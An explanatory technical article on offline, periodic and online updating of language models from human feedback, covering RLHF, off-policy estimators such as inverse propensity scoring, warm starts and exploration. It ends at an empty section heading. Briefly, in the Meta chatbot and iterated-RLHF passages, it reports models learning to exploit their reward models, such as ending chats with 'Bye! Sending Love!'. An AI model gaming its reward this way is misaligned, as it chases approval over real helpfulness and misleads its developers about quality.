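# Offline and online model updates from human feedback in language systems

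## What is the difference between offline and online updates?

Chatbots, translation services and code-completion tools can learn from their users' reactions. The operator turns reactions to the system's outputs into training data, and training changes the model that will produce the next outputs. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. In an offline update, the operator collects a batch of reactions and then retrains the model on them. In an online update, the model changes in small steps while reactions are still coming in.

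In practice, "offline" and "online" refer to several other decisions as well as the timing of updates, and research communities differ on which decisions they include.

### Kinds of feedback

*Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that learn from people, sorts feedback into four types. Binary feedback, a like or a dislike, is easy to collect but doesn't capture opinions in between. Scaled feedback, such as a five-point rating, captures some of them. Written feedback gives the operator much more information about what the person wanted, but a machine has to interpret it. The fourth type is counterfactual examples, in which a person edits a text to show how the right answer would change if some detail were different.

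Rankings and corrections are also common. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, illustrates the formats with a Portuguese sentence that calls Portuguese food the best in the world. A machine translates it as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." The translation gets a numerical score of 0.7, which doesn't show that it reversed the meaning. A detailed annotation marks "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error.

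Rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores, according to *Bridging the Gap*, but they are not necessarily more reliable. Two translations that differ by a few words, for example, are hard to rank. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, cite a machine translation experiment in which raters agreed more on five-point ratings than on choices between two translations. After filtering, agreement was 0.51 for the ratings and 0.39 for the choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

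People also give feedback without meaning to. Someone who copies a translation unchanged probably liked it, and someone who rewrites it probably did not. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a similar signal in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor's code editor suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. The model that makes these suggestions handles over 400 million requests a day. Almost all feedback from ordinary users, explicit or implicit, is limited to the one output the person saw and carries no information about the alternatives. This is called bandit feedback.

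### The two definitions as formulas

Wang and colleagues define an offline update as retraining the model from scratch after collecting feedback, and an online update as training the model while collecting it. Both definitions can be written as short formulas.

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\theta_0$ for their initial values. Each stored example $z_i$ pairs an input with the output that the feedback supports. The loss $\ell(\theta; z_i)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on that example. An offline update on $N$ stored examples is then

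$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; z_i), \qquad \text{with the search starting at } \theta_0 .$$

The sum includes all stored data, both the original training data and the new feedback. Older examples count as much as newer ones unless the operator weights them differently. Only the data carries over from the previous update.

An online update uses only the latest piece of feedback, $z_t$:

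$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell(\theta_t; z_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights towards a lower loss on the new example. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the order of the feedback matters and mistakes are harder to undo. An operator who finds a malicious example in a stored batch can delete it and retrain, but an online learner has already used the example to update its weights.

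### Policies, rewards and reward models

These formulas assume that feedback supplies an output worth imitating, but a thumbs-down only marks an answer as bad, without showing what a good one would have been. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from scores instead of correct answers, can use this kind of feedback, and most recent work on language models uses reinforcement learning terms.

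A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens already written. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of three tokens, that is

$$\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\theta}(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_{\theta}(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \pi_{\theta}(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

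A reward is a number that the training algorithm uses as a measure of how good an output was. Jackson and colleagues give a simple example in which Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The company can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average. This is positive only when $p$ exceeds 25%, so a policy that maximises reward will show nothing when the chance of acceptance is lower. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's length.

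People cannot rate every output that a model tries out during training. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the reward of outputs that nobody has rated. If it gives two answers the rewards $r(y)$ and $r(y')$, a common formula turns them into the probability that a person would prefer the first:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}.$$

Rewards of 2 and 1, for example, imply a 73% chance that the person picks the first answer. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

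Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, combines these parts. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, an algorithm samples answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. The two models can be updated on different schedules. For example, the reward model can stay frozen for weeks while the policy changes at every step.

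Feedback is also classified by which model wrote the rated outputs. It is on-policy if they came from the version of the model that training is now updating, and off-policy if they came from an older or different model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that off-policy data can contain good behaviour that the model would not yet reliably produce by itself, while on-policy data lets training correct the model in the situations it gets into. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions* appendix, people who tune models on preferences often use "on-policy" more loosely, for data from the same edition of the model, such as the checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) at which preference training began.

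### Four choices behind two words

An operator who wants to learn from feedback has to settle four things, and "offline" and "online" often answer all of them at once.

The first is how much feedback to gather before an update. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares several schedules using a simulator in place of human raters. The online version adjusts its models after every 64 choices between two answers, the periodic version after every 400 such batches (25,600 choices), and the offline version only after collecting all the choices, up to 200,000. Cursor also calls its method online, but Jackson and colleagues need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor handles some 25 to 33 million requests in that time. Many of them lead to no visible suggestion,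 but Cursor's online batch may well be larger than DeepMind's offline one.

Whether each update restarts training or continues from the previous result is a separate matter. In the periodic version of Asghari and colleagues, both the reward model and the policy return to their initial weights in every round and train again on all the data so far. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes an experiment that also uses large batches but continues from the previous result. The model trains on half of the stored logs and then answers new questions, and a simulated user's reactions to those answers are used for a second, incremental update. Some methods combine elements of both approaches. In the online procedure of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), each round collects feedback on the current policy's answers, but every update is still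 relative to the original policy rather than the previous one.

The operator also decides which version of the model produces the outputs for rating. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) vary this choice. They use one copy of the model to write answers and train another, copying the trained weights to the first every $s$ training steps. They call training online when $s = 1$, where the answers always come from the latest weights, and offline when $s = \infty$, where all the answers come from the starting model. They call settings of 5, 10 and 100 semi-online.

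The last factor is when users receive the new version. Training can run all day on a server that customers never use. Jackson and colleagues write that most language model providers release a new model only every few months. Cursor has a particular reason to release quickly: its training method needs on-policy data, which it can get only by giving programmers the latest checkpoint.

These choices can be combined freely. For example, suppose a support chatbot answers questions about internet routers, and 200 customers a day press thumbs up or thumbs down.

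| Set-up | Feedback per update | Starting weights | Version behind the rated answers | Release to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly rebuild | about 18,000 ratings | original | the version live all quarter | end of quarter |
| Weekly rebuild | 1,400 new ratings plus all earlier ones | original | every version so far | every Monday |
| Weekly top-up | 1,400 new ratings | last week's | last week's version | every Monday |
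| Live learning | 1 rating | current | current version | at once |
| Live learning, monthly release | 1 rating | current | last month's release | once a month |

The quarterly rebuild is an offline update in the strict sense of Wang and colleagues, and live learning is an online one. Both weekly set-ups are periodic updates, which are repeated rounds of collecting a batch, retraining and redeploying. The last row is hard to classify because its training rule is exactly the online formula, but customers wait a month for any improvement. During that month, the model in training drifts away from the model customers are rating, so the feedback becomes more off-policy each day.

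### One vocabulary, several comparisons

In reinforcement learning, "offline" usually means learning from a dataset that is collected once and does not change during training, as in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The definition does not depend on whether training starts from scratch. Under this usage, a single week's training run of the chatbot is offline in both weekly set-ups, because the ratings have already been collected. The full cycle is not offline, since each new version is released and gathers more data. The weekly rebuild resembles what Levine and colleagues call classic off-policy learning, in which data from all earlier policies accumulates in a buffer and is used to train the next one.

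Papers use related terms inconsistently. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, warns that some authors use "batch" to mean "offline", while others use it for methods that keep gathering new data in batches. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning, because an online method may also train on outputs from slightly older versions of the model. Many papers don't distinguish the two. *Humanline* (2025), for example, states that it shortens "online on-policy" to "online" for brevity and to match the literature.

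Papers disagree most sharply about these terms when they describe RLHF. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) call a method online if the policy keeps generating new answers during training and a preference model evaluates them. The preference model is trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, the same set that their offline method uses directly, so people give no new feedback. Asghari and colleagues use the term "offline RLHF" for almost the same arrangement, in which they gather all the choices at the outset, fit a reward model, and have the policy generate new answers for the reward model to compare.

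Both usages are valid. Tang and colleagues use the terms to distinguish where the answers come from, while Asghari and colleagues use them to distinguish when the human judgements arrive. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the second usage, as does *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one that wrote the 2021 survey. Both works classify the standard RLHF recipe as offline learning. A finding that "online beats offline" in the first sense concerns fresh outputs rather than fresh feedback, so it is little help in deciding whether a company should hurry to train on its latest ratings.

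Another usage distinguishes offline from online learning by whether the model has been deployed. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses "offline training" for training on the developer's servers with data prepared in advance, and "online learning" for what the model learns in use. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, makes the same distinction and lists update frequency as a separate dimension. Keeping the two separate is probably clearer, because a system can learn in use and still update only once a week.

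### The survey's rule of thumb

Wang and colleagues call offline updates "suitable for noisy feedback with complex models" because these updates do not have to be immediate. The delay leaves time to process the feedback and train a large model. They write that online updates are effective for dialogue and conversational question answering, where recent input is crucial to the system's reasoning. They support both recommendations with example systems but do not compare the two approaches directly, so the advice is best read as a hypothesis.

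Its reasons for each kind of update also cover less than its definitions do. The case for offline updates is only a case for waiting. An operator who waits a week can filter the ratings, then either restart from the original weights or continue from the current ones, and the argument gives no reason to prefer restarting. The operator also has to do the filtering, because a rebuild on 18,000 unfiltered ratings would include all the careless and hostile ones. The case for online updates has a different gap, because a present-day language model takes the conversation so far as part of its input. It can use what a customer said a minute ago without any change to its weights. An update is necessary only when the lesson has to outlast the conversation or reach other customers.

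The two halves can also conflict for the same system. Feedback on a support chatbot is noisy, since customers may press the wrong button or punish a correct answer because they dislike the returns policy. Recent input matters too, because a faulty router update can change what customers ask about overnight. The survey runs into this difficulty when it discusses dialogue systems. It calls the offline loop potentially more robust there, because user feedback can mislead and direct updates are risky. The warning comes from Kreutzer and colleagues, who advise operators to log the judgements and train on them later.

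## How does a system retrain on a batch of collected feedback?

To retrain a model on a batch of feedback, the operator logs what people asked, what the model answered and how they reacted, then cleans the log, trains on it, tests the result and releases it. Training is the hardest part, because the log holds feedback only on the old model's outputs that users saw.

### From log to release

Each log entry needs an input $x_t$, an output $y_t$ and a reward $\delta_t$ computed from the person's reaction. Storing the probability with which the model chose the output is also useful, because some training methods need it and it is hard to reconstruct after a new model replaces the old one.

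*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline for Meta's AI chatbot. Users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, but hearts were slightly better than thumbs-up ratings at predicting whether new users would still be active in their second week. Each entry in the feedback data contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and whether the user gave it a heart.

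The operator then combines repeated reactions to the same output. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues took 148,000 star ratings from eBay shoppers for 69,412 machine-translated product titles and averaged the ratings for each title. If some raters are stricter than others, the operator can also standardise each person's scores, an option that Kreutzer and colleagues mention in their 2020 review of offline learning.

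Filtering removes entries that are likely to mislead the system. eBay also logged which translated titles shoppers clicked after a search. The researchers dropped searches that had probably gone wrong, such as those where the product's title contained almost none of the words in the translated query. They kept 164,065 entries, 15% of the original log.

Filtering shrinks the log and doesn't always help. In the eBay experiment, training on titles with a five-star average raised the translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 28.38 to 34.35. A random selection of the same size raised it to 34.16, and the whole unfiltered log raised it to 34.47. The model had never seen product titles before, so it probably learned from the titles and not from the ratings. Training on a random subset of equal size is an easy way to check any filter.

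Meta did little filtering. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so a model trained on hearts sometimes penalises valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They left the examples in and relied on a separate safety reward. They also rebalanced the data so that answers with hearts made up 10% of the million training examples.

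The simplest method is to train the model to imitate well-received outputs. Meta instead trained a reward model to predict how likely a response was to receive a heart from a user. The language model then generated four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the answer with the highest score. Other prompts in the same run used rewards for helpfulness and safety. One run took one to two days on 256 H100 processors.

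Before training, the operator sets some of the log aside for testing. This held-out data can show whether a reward model predicts reactions to old answers, but not to the new model's answers, which users haven't seen yet. Meta therefore checked its reward model against ten earlier releases. It used the reward model to score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the changes live tests had found in how often users gave hearts. The correlation was 0.95, high enough to use the scores to stop a bad version before release. However, Meta had not trained those ten versions to earn hearts. The correlation may be weaker for versions trained that way, because they can learn to exploit the reward model, for example by ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

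The last check is a live test on a share of users. Meta randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. A small weight on the heart reward produced 9.7% more hearts than no weight, and a larger one produced 28% more. The larger weight also reduced helpfulness more than the small one did, as measured by Meta's helpfulness reward model.

### Why logs mislead

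Suppose the router chatbot has two possible answers to complaints about dropped connections. Answer A tells the customer to restart the router, and answer B tells them to update its software. The old policy shows A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Customers give A an average reward of 0.5 and B an average of 0.9. The operator is considering a new policy that would show A 20% of the time and B 80%.

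The average reward in the log is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$. This describes the old policy and understates the new one, because the log contains few examples of the answer that the new policy prefers. Inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, corrects the imbalance. It multiplies each logged reward by the output's probability under the new policy $\pi_\theta$ and divides it by the probability under the old policy $\mu$:

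$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid x_t)}.$$

With 1,000 log entries, the calculation is as follows.

| Answer | Entries | Average reward | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| B | 200 | 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.72 |

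The estimate is 0.82, which equals the new policy's true expected reward, $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9$. Training with IPS searches for the weights $\theta$ that maximize this estimate.

The correction becomes unreliable when the two policies differ a lot. If the old policy had shown B only 1% of the time, each rating of B would have a weight of 80, and about ten customers would largely determine the result. Long outputs make this worse, since the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 2% more likely, the weight for the whole answer is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52.

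IPS fails if the old system always shows A. Every entry then has a weight of $0.2 / 1$, and the estimate for the new policy is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ instead of 0.82. A policy that always shows A gets an estimate of 0.5, so training would favor the worse answer. No reweighting can fix this, because the log would be the same if customers hated B. Depending on the reward for B, the new policy's average reward could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90.

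Kreutzer and colleagues point out that production systems usually show their most likely output, to avoid giving users inferior ones. They cite theoretical results according to which learning is impossible in general from logs collected without exploration (trying other outputs).

### Remedies for one-sided logs

The methods in their review make learning from such logs workable, though each one repairs a different defect. Deterministic propensity matching, or DPM, deals with the missing probabilities. It sets the old probability to 1 for every logged output:

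$$\hat V_{\text{DPM}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t).$$

DPM has no more information about B than IPS has, and its estimate in the example is still 0.10. It relies on varied inputs in place of varied outputs. A translation system shows only one translation of each sentence, but it may translate "bank" as a financial institution in one sentence and as the side of a river in another. Ratings of both translations can teach the model which contexts suit which word.

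DPM also rewards the model for repeating mediocre outputs. Suppose the log holds a good translation with a reward of 0.9 and, for a different sentence, a poor one with a reward of 0.1. DPM reaches its highest value when the model gives both of them a probability of 1. The operator can stop training before the model gets that far, or use self-normalisation, which divides by the total probability that the model gives to the logged outputs:

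$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{t} \delta_t \, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}.$$

If both translations have a probability of 1, the estimate is $1.0 / 2 = 0.5$. If the model lowers the poor translation's probability to 0.1, the estimate rises to $0.91 / 1.1$, or about 0.83, so repeating everything in the log no longer improves it. The estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows.

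The sum in the denominator covers the whole log, and recomputing it at every training step would be too slow for a large network. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, therefore compute it with the weights from an earlier point in training and refresh it periodically. They call this a one-step-late update. But a fixed denominator changes only the size of a step, so a step on a poor output with a positive reward still makes that output more likely. Lawrence and Riezler concede that the method loses its formal justification but argue that it works in practice.

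A reward baseline lets training discourage bad outputs. When rewards range from 0 to 1, an output with the lowest reward has no effect on training. Subtracting the running average makes below-average rewards negative. In the translation example, the average is 0.5, so the rewards become 0.4 and −0.4, and training lowers the poor translation's probability.

Only the doubly robust objective addresses the missing feedback on B. It uses a reward estimator $\hat\delta$, which is a reward model trained on the log, to fill in rewards for outputs that nobody saw:

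$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \big(\delta_t - \hat\delta(x_t, y_t)\big)\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) + \sum_{y'} \hat\delta(x_t, y')\, \pi_\theta(y' \mid x_t) \Big].$$

The second part adds up the estimated rewards of outputs $y'$ that the new policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. The first part corrects the estimate wherever the log contains an actual reward. Suppose the old system always showed A, and the estimator predicts 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. The second part is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. Customers actually gave A 0.5, so the first part is $(0.5 - 0.6) \times 0.2 = -0.02$. The total is 0.74, which is much closer to the true 0.82 than 0.10 is. The remaining error comes entirely from the estimate for B, which can't be corrected because the log has no rewards for B.

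The objective therefore depends on how well the estimator predicts rewards for unseen outputs. Kreutzer and colleagues cite a translation study in which this objective did best, and simulations in which it greatly narrowed the gap between offline and online learning. On eBay's star ratings, a variant of the objective reached 28.41 BLEU, practically the same as the model's 28.38 before training on the ratings. The estimator's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual ratings (0.12), and it overrated translations with serious faults. Standard RLHF is more exposed to this problem because it relies on the reward model's scores for new outputs and has no term that corrects them with logged rewards.

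### An experiment with map questions

Lawrence and Riezler tested several of these methods on a semantic parser, a system that translates a question into a database query. Their parser answered questions about OpenStreetMap, such as how many hotels there are in Paris. Feedback on the answers would have been impractical because few people would count the 951 Paris hotels in the database, and writing correct queries takes expertise. The researchers instead converted each of the parser's queries into simple statements, such as that the town is Paris and that the question asks for a number, and people marked each statement as right or wrong.

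Researchers first trained a parser on 2,000 questions with correct queries. It reached an F1 score of 57.45%. F1 combines the share of questions answered correctly with the share of answers that were correct. The parser then wrote one query for each of 1,000 new questions. Five queries were invalid, and nine people split the other 995 between them, judging each query once. A judgement took 16.4 seconds on average, and most took less than ten seconds.

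People marked every statement as right for 531 of the queries. The simplest method imitated these and ignored the rest. DPM with one reward per query uses the same 531, because an incorrect query has a reward of 0 and drops out of the sum. Token-level rewards can also use partly correct queries. Each judgement applies to the tokens behind that statement, and the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j} \delta_{t,j} \, \log \pi_\theta(y_{t,j} \mid x_t, y_{t,1}, \dots, y_{t,j-1}),$$

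where $\delta_{t,j}$ is 1 if token $j$ belongs to a correct statement and 0 otherwise. In effect, the parser imitates the correct parts of each query and ignores the wrong ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger log of 22,765 questions. This time a program generated the feedback by comparing the parser's queries with the correct ones. All results are averages over three runs.

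| Method | F1 with human feedback | F1 with simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitation of fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| DPM | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| DPM, one-step-late | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token-level rewards | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token-level rewards, one-step-late | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, the best method gained about one percentage point, a significant improvement over both the starting parser and imitation. The gain with simulated feedback was seven points, but the simulated log was 23 times as large and contained no human mistakes, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of size and clean feedback.

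Plain imitation accounts for 5.77 of the 6.96 points gained in the simulation, where it also beat DPM. The special objectives mattered less than having many correct examples to copy. More detailed feedback helped in both experiments, mostly by teaching the parser better labels. For a question about the closest florist, the starting parser searched for land used for retail, and the retrained one searched for florists. Detailed feedback also worked best on eBay's data, where the translation model reached a BLEU score of 34.52 when it received a reward for each word that matched the shopper's search.

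### Restarting or continuing

The operator also has to choose which weights to start training from. Continuing from the current weights, called a warm start, usually takes less computation because the model already fits most of the data. Restarting is easier to reproduce because the result depends only on the stored data, the training code and the random seed.

Restarting also makes bad data easier to remove. If the operator of the router chatbot discovers in week ten that a group of hostile users submitted ratings in week three, they can retrain without those ratings in one training run. If each weekly update builds on the last, the operator has to go back to the checkpoint from week two, if it still exists, and repeat eight updates.

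Warm starts can also produce a worse model. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. They compared it with one trained on all the data from a random start. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but on new images the warm-started classifier was right 74.4% of the time and the other 78.0%. On a harder dataset the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. Even a few passes over the first half caused part of this loss in accuracy. Some settings closed the gap, but with them the warm start no longer saved time.

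They noticed that at the start of the second phase, new images caused much larger weight changes than familiar ones. To correct this, they used "shrink and perturb", which multiplies all the weights by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise before training continues. Shrinking makes the model less confident about familiar images, so old and new images affect the weights more equally. With a factor of 0.6, the classifier was as accurate as one trained from scratch and trained much faster. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) combined shrink and perturb with other changes and matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch with up to 2.7 times less computation, also on images.

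These results don't transfer directly to large language models. Developers pretrain such a model on an enormous amount of text and wouldn't discard that work to add 18,000 ratings. Retraining "from scratch" therefore usually means starting from the pretrained model, or from a version already tuned to follow instructions, so even a restart is a warm start in the sense of Ash and Adams. They found that a warm start often helps when new data is scarce, as feedback is compared with pretraining data, and can hurt when new data is plentiful.

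Experiments with language models generally favour continuing to train the existing weights over restarting from scratch. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 0.1 billion weights on Wikipedia text and then on a broader mixture. Resetting all the weights between the two stages gave worse results than continuing, although full resets had often helped with images. A partial reset that made the weights easier to train while changing them as little as possible worked best.

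In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated models of 3 billion weights with web pages from 114 monthly collections. The updated models nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation, but only if each update also included older pages. Without those pages, the models forgot much of what they had learned. The older pages were less useful for fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch, where they could make results worse.

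Two other studies found that continuing to train an existing model loses little accuracy. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), average accuracy on thirteen tasks stayed within 0.01 of the original models after further training on newer text. *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* (2025) compared a full refresh with incremental training, which takes less compute, for models that work with code. On the newest code, the refreshed model scored 0.578 and the incrementally trained one 0.523. On older code they were almost equal, at 0.573 and 0.561. A full refresh may still be worth the extra compute when the newest material matters most.

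Very long training can make a language model worse at learning new things, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned more slowly, but this happened later in the larger ones. Extrapolating from this trend, the researchers expect the problem to begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

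Feedback alone will rarely reach that scale. If each of the 18,000 quarterly ratings came with 500 tokens of text, the batch would contain 9 million tokens. But pretraining can reach it, and *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make later tuning less effective. Going back to the pretrained model would not help in that case, because the damage happened during pretraining.

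These language model studies all concern new text. With human feedback, the main reason to restart is probably to escape earlier mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small model, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit the reward model. The most reliable approach was to return to the instruction-tuned model each round and train the reward model on the feedback from all rounds. This resembles the strict offline update, but it is practical because the restart repeats only the tuning, not the pretraining.

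## How does a system update while feedback is still arriving?

In an online update, the router chatbot receives a question and samples an answer from its current policy. The customer reacts, the system converts the reaction into a reward, and a gradient step changes the weights. The next customer gets an answer from the changed policy.

Converting feedback into rewards takes some care when people react while the system is still acting. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, had people type instructions to a software character in a card-collecting game and press a positive or negative button as it moved. The researchers shifted each press back by 0.2 seconds, to allow for human response time, and matched it to the move on screen at that moment. A move got a reward of 1 if its presses were mostly positive and −1 if they were mostly negative.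 This gave about 63% of moves a reward. Copying rewards back to earlier moves that had none raised the share to 82%, and about 7% of the rewards were wrong with or without this step.

### One step in numbers

A standard update rule is the policy gradient with a baseline:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,(\delta_t - b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y_t \mid x_t).$$

Moving along the gradient makes the shown answer $y_t$ more likely. As in training on a log, the baseline $b_t$ is usually the running average of earlier rewards, so a reward $\delta_t$ below that average makes the answer less likely.

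Suppose the chatbot again chooses between answer A (restart the router) and answer B (update its software), and that a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of B: $\pi(B) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient is $1-\pi(B)$ when the customer sees B and $-\pi(B)$ when the customer sees A. The policy shows B 20% of the time, so $\theta = -1.386$. Half of the customers who see A press thumbs up, and 90% of those who see B do. If the reward is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 otherwise, the running average is 0.58.

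The next customer sees B and likes it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.58) \times 0.8 = 0.168$. The weight rises to −1.218, and the following customer has a 22.8% chance of seeing B. The customer could also have seen A or pressed thumbs down:

| Answer shown | Reaction | Chance of this case | Change in θ | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | thumbs up | 40% | −0.042 | 19.3% |
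| A | thumbs down | 40% | +0.058 | 20.9% |
| B | thumbs up | 18% | +0.168 | 22.8% |
| B | thumbs down | 2% | −0.232 | 16.5% |

The average of these changes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.032. The slope of the policy's expected reward is 0.064, and multiplying it by the learning rate also gives 0.032. The update is therefore unbiased, meaning that on average it moves the weight exactly as the true slope would. Individual steps are noisy, though. The largest is seven times the average, and 42% go in the wrong direction. Without the baseline, the average would be the same, but the variance of the steps would be more than four times as large.

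### Feedback on an older policy's answers

The plain update is unbiased only if the current policy generated the rated answers. Suppose customers still use last month's release, which shows A 80% of the time, while the model in training has moved to an even split. The slope of its expected reward is 0.1 in favour of B. Without a baseline, the plain update averages −0.11 before multiplication by the learning rate, so it moves the model towards A, because customers rate A four times as often as B. A baseline of 0.58 corrects the direction but not the size, giving 0.064. Inverse propensity weights, $0.5/0.8$ for A and $0.5/0.2$ for B, restore the correct value of 0.1.

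Suhr and Artzi used such weights, capped at 1, because they trained each new version on the feedback from all earlier rounds. The weights also keep negative examples from making the gradients explode. Each time the model trains on a rejected move, the move's probability falls further, and the logarithm in the update has no lower limit. If the probability has already fallen from 20% to 1%, the weight is 0.05, so training on the move again has little effect.

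Over eleven rounds of play with people, the share of instructions the character carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of this gain came from people learning to give better instructions. When the researchers randomly assigned players to the first or last version at the end, the first reached 70.4%, up from its original 66.7%, and the last reached 83.6%. The updates were periodic, though, since the researchers retrained the model from scratch each round.

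### Why the model has to explore

With bandit feedback, the policy shapes its own future training data. Suppose the chatbot tries A and B once each and from then on shows whichever has the higher average reward. There is a 5% chance that A gets a thumbs up and B a thumbs down. If that happens, A's average later falls towards 0.5 but never reaches B's average of 0, so the chatbot never shows B again, even though B is better.

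A policy trained by gradient steps can get stuck in a similar way. If the probability of B falls to 0.1%, only one customer in a thousand sees it. The average step towards B is then 160 times smaller than when its probability is 20%, so recovery takes a very long time.

The simplest way to get feedback on alternative answers is random exploration, where the system usually shows its top-ranked answer but picks one at random in, say, 5% of cases. This works when there are only a few possible answers. A language model can produce a vast number of word sequences, almost all of them nonsense. Developers therefore usually sample from the model's own probability distribution, called its policy, so that plausible alternatives appear often and absurd ones almost never.

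A setting called the temperature controls how much the samples vary. The model divides its score for each option by the temperature $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities. If A and B have probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T=1$, they have 67% and 33% at $T=2$, and 94% and 6% at $T=0.5$. Raising the temperature increases exploration, which gives the system more to learn from, but more customers then receive an answer the system scores lower.

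### An early example in machine translation

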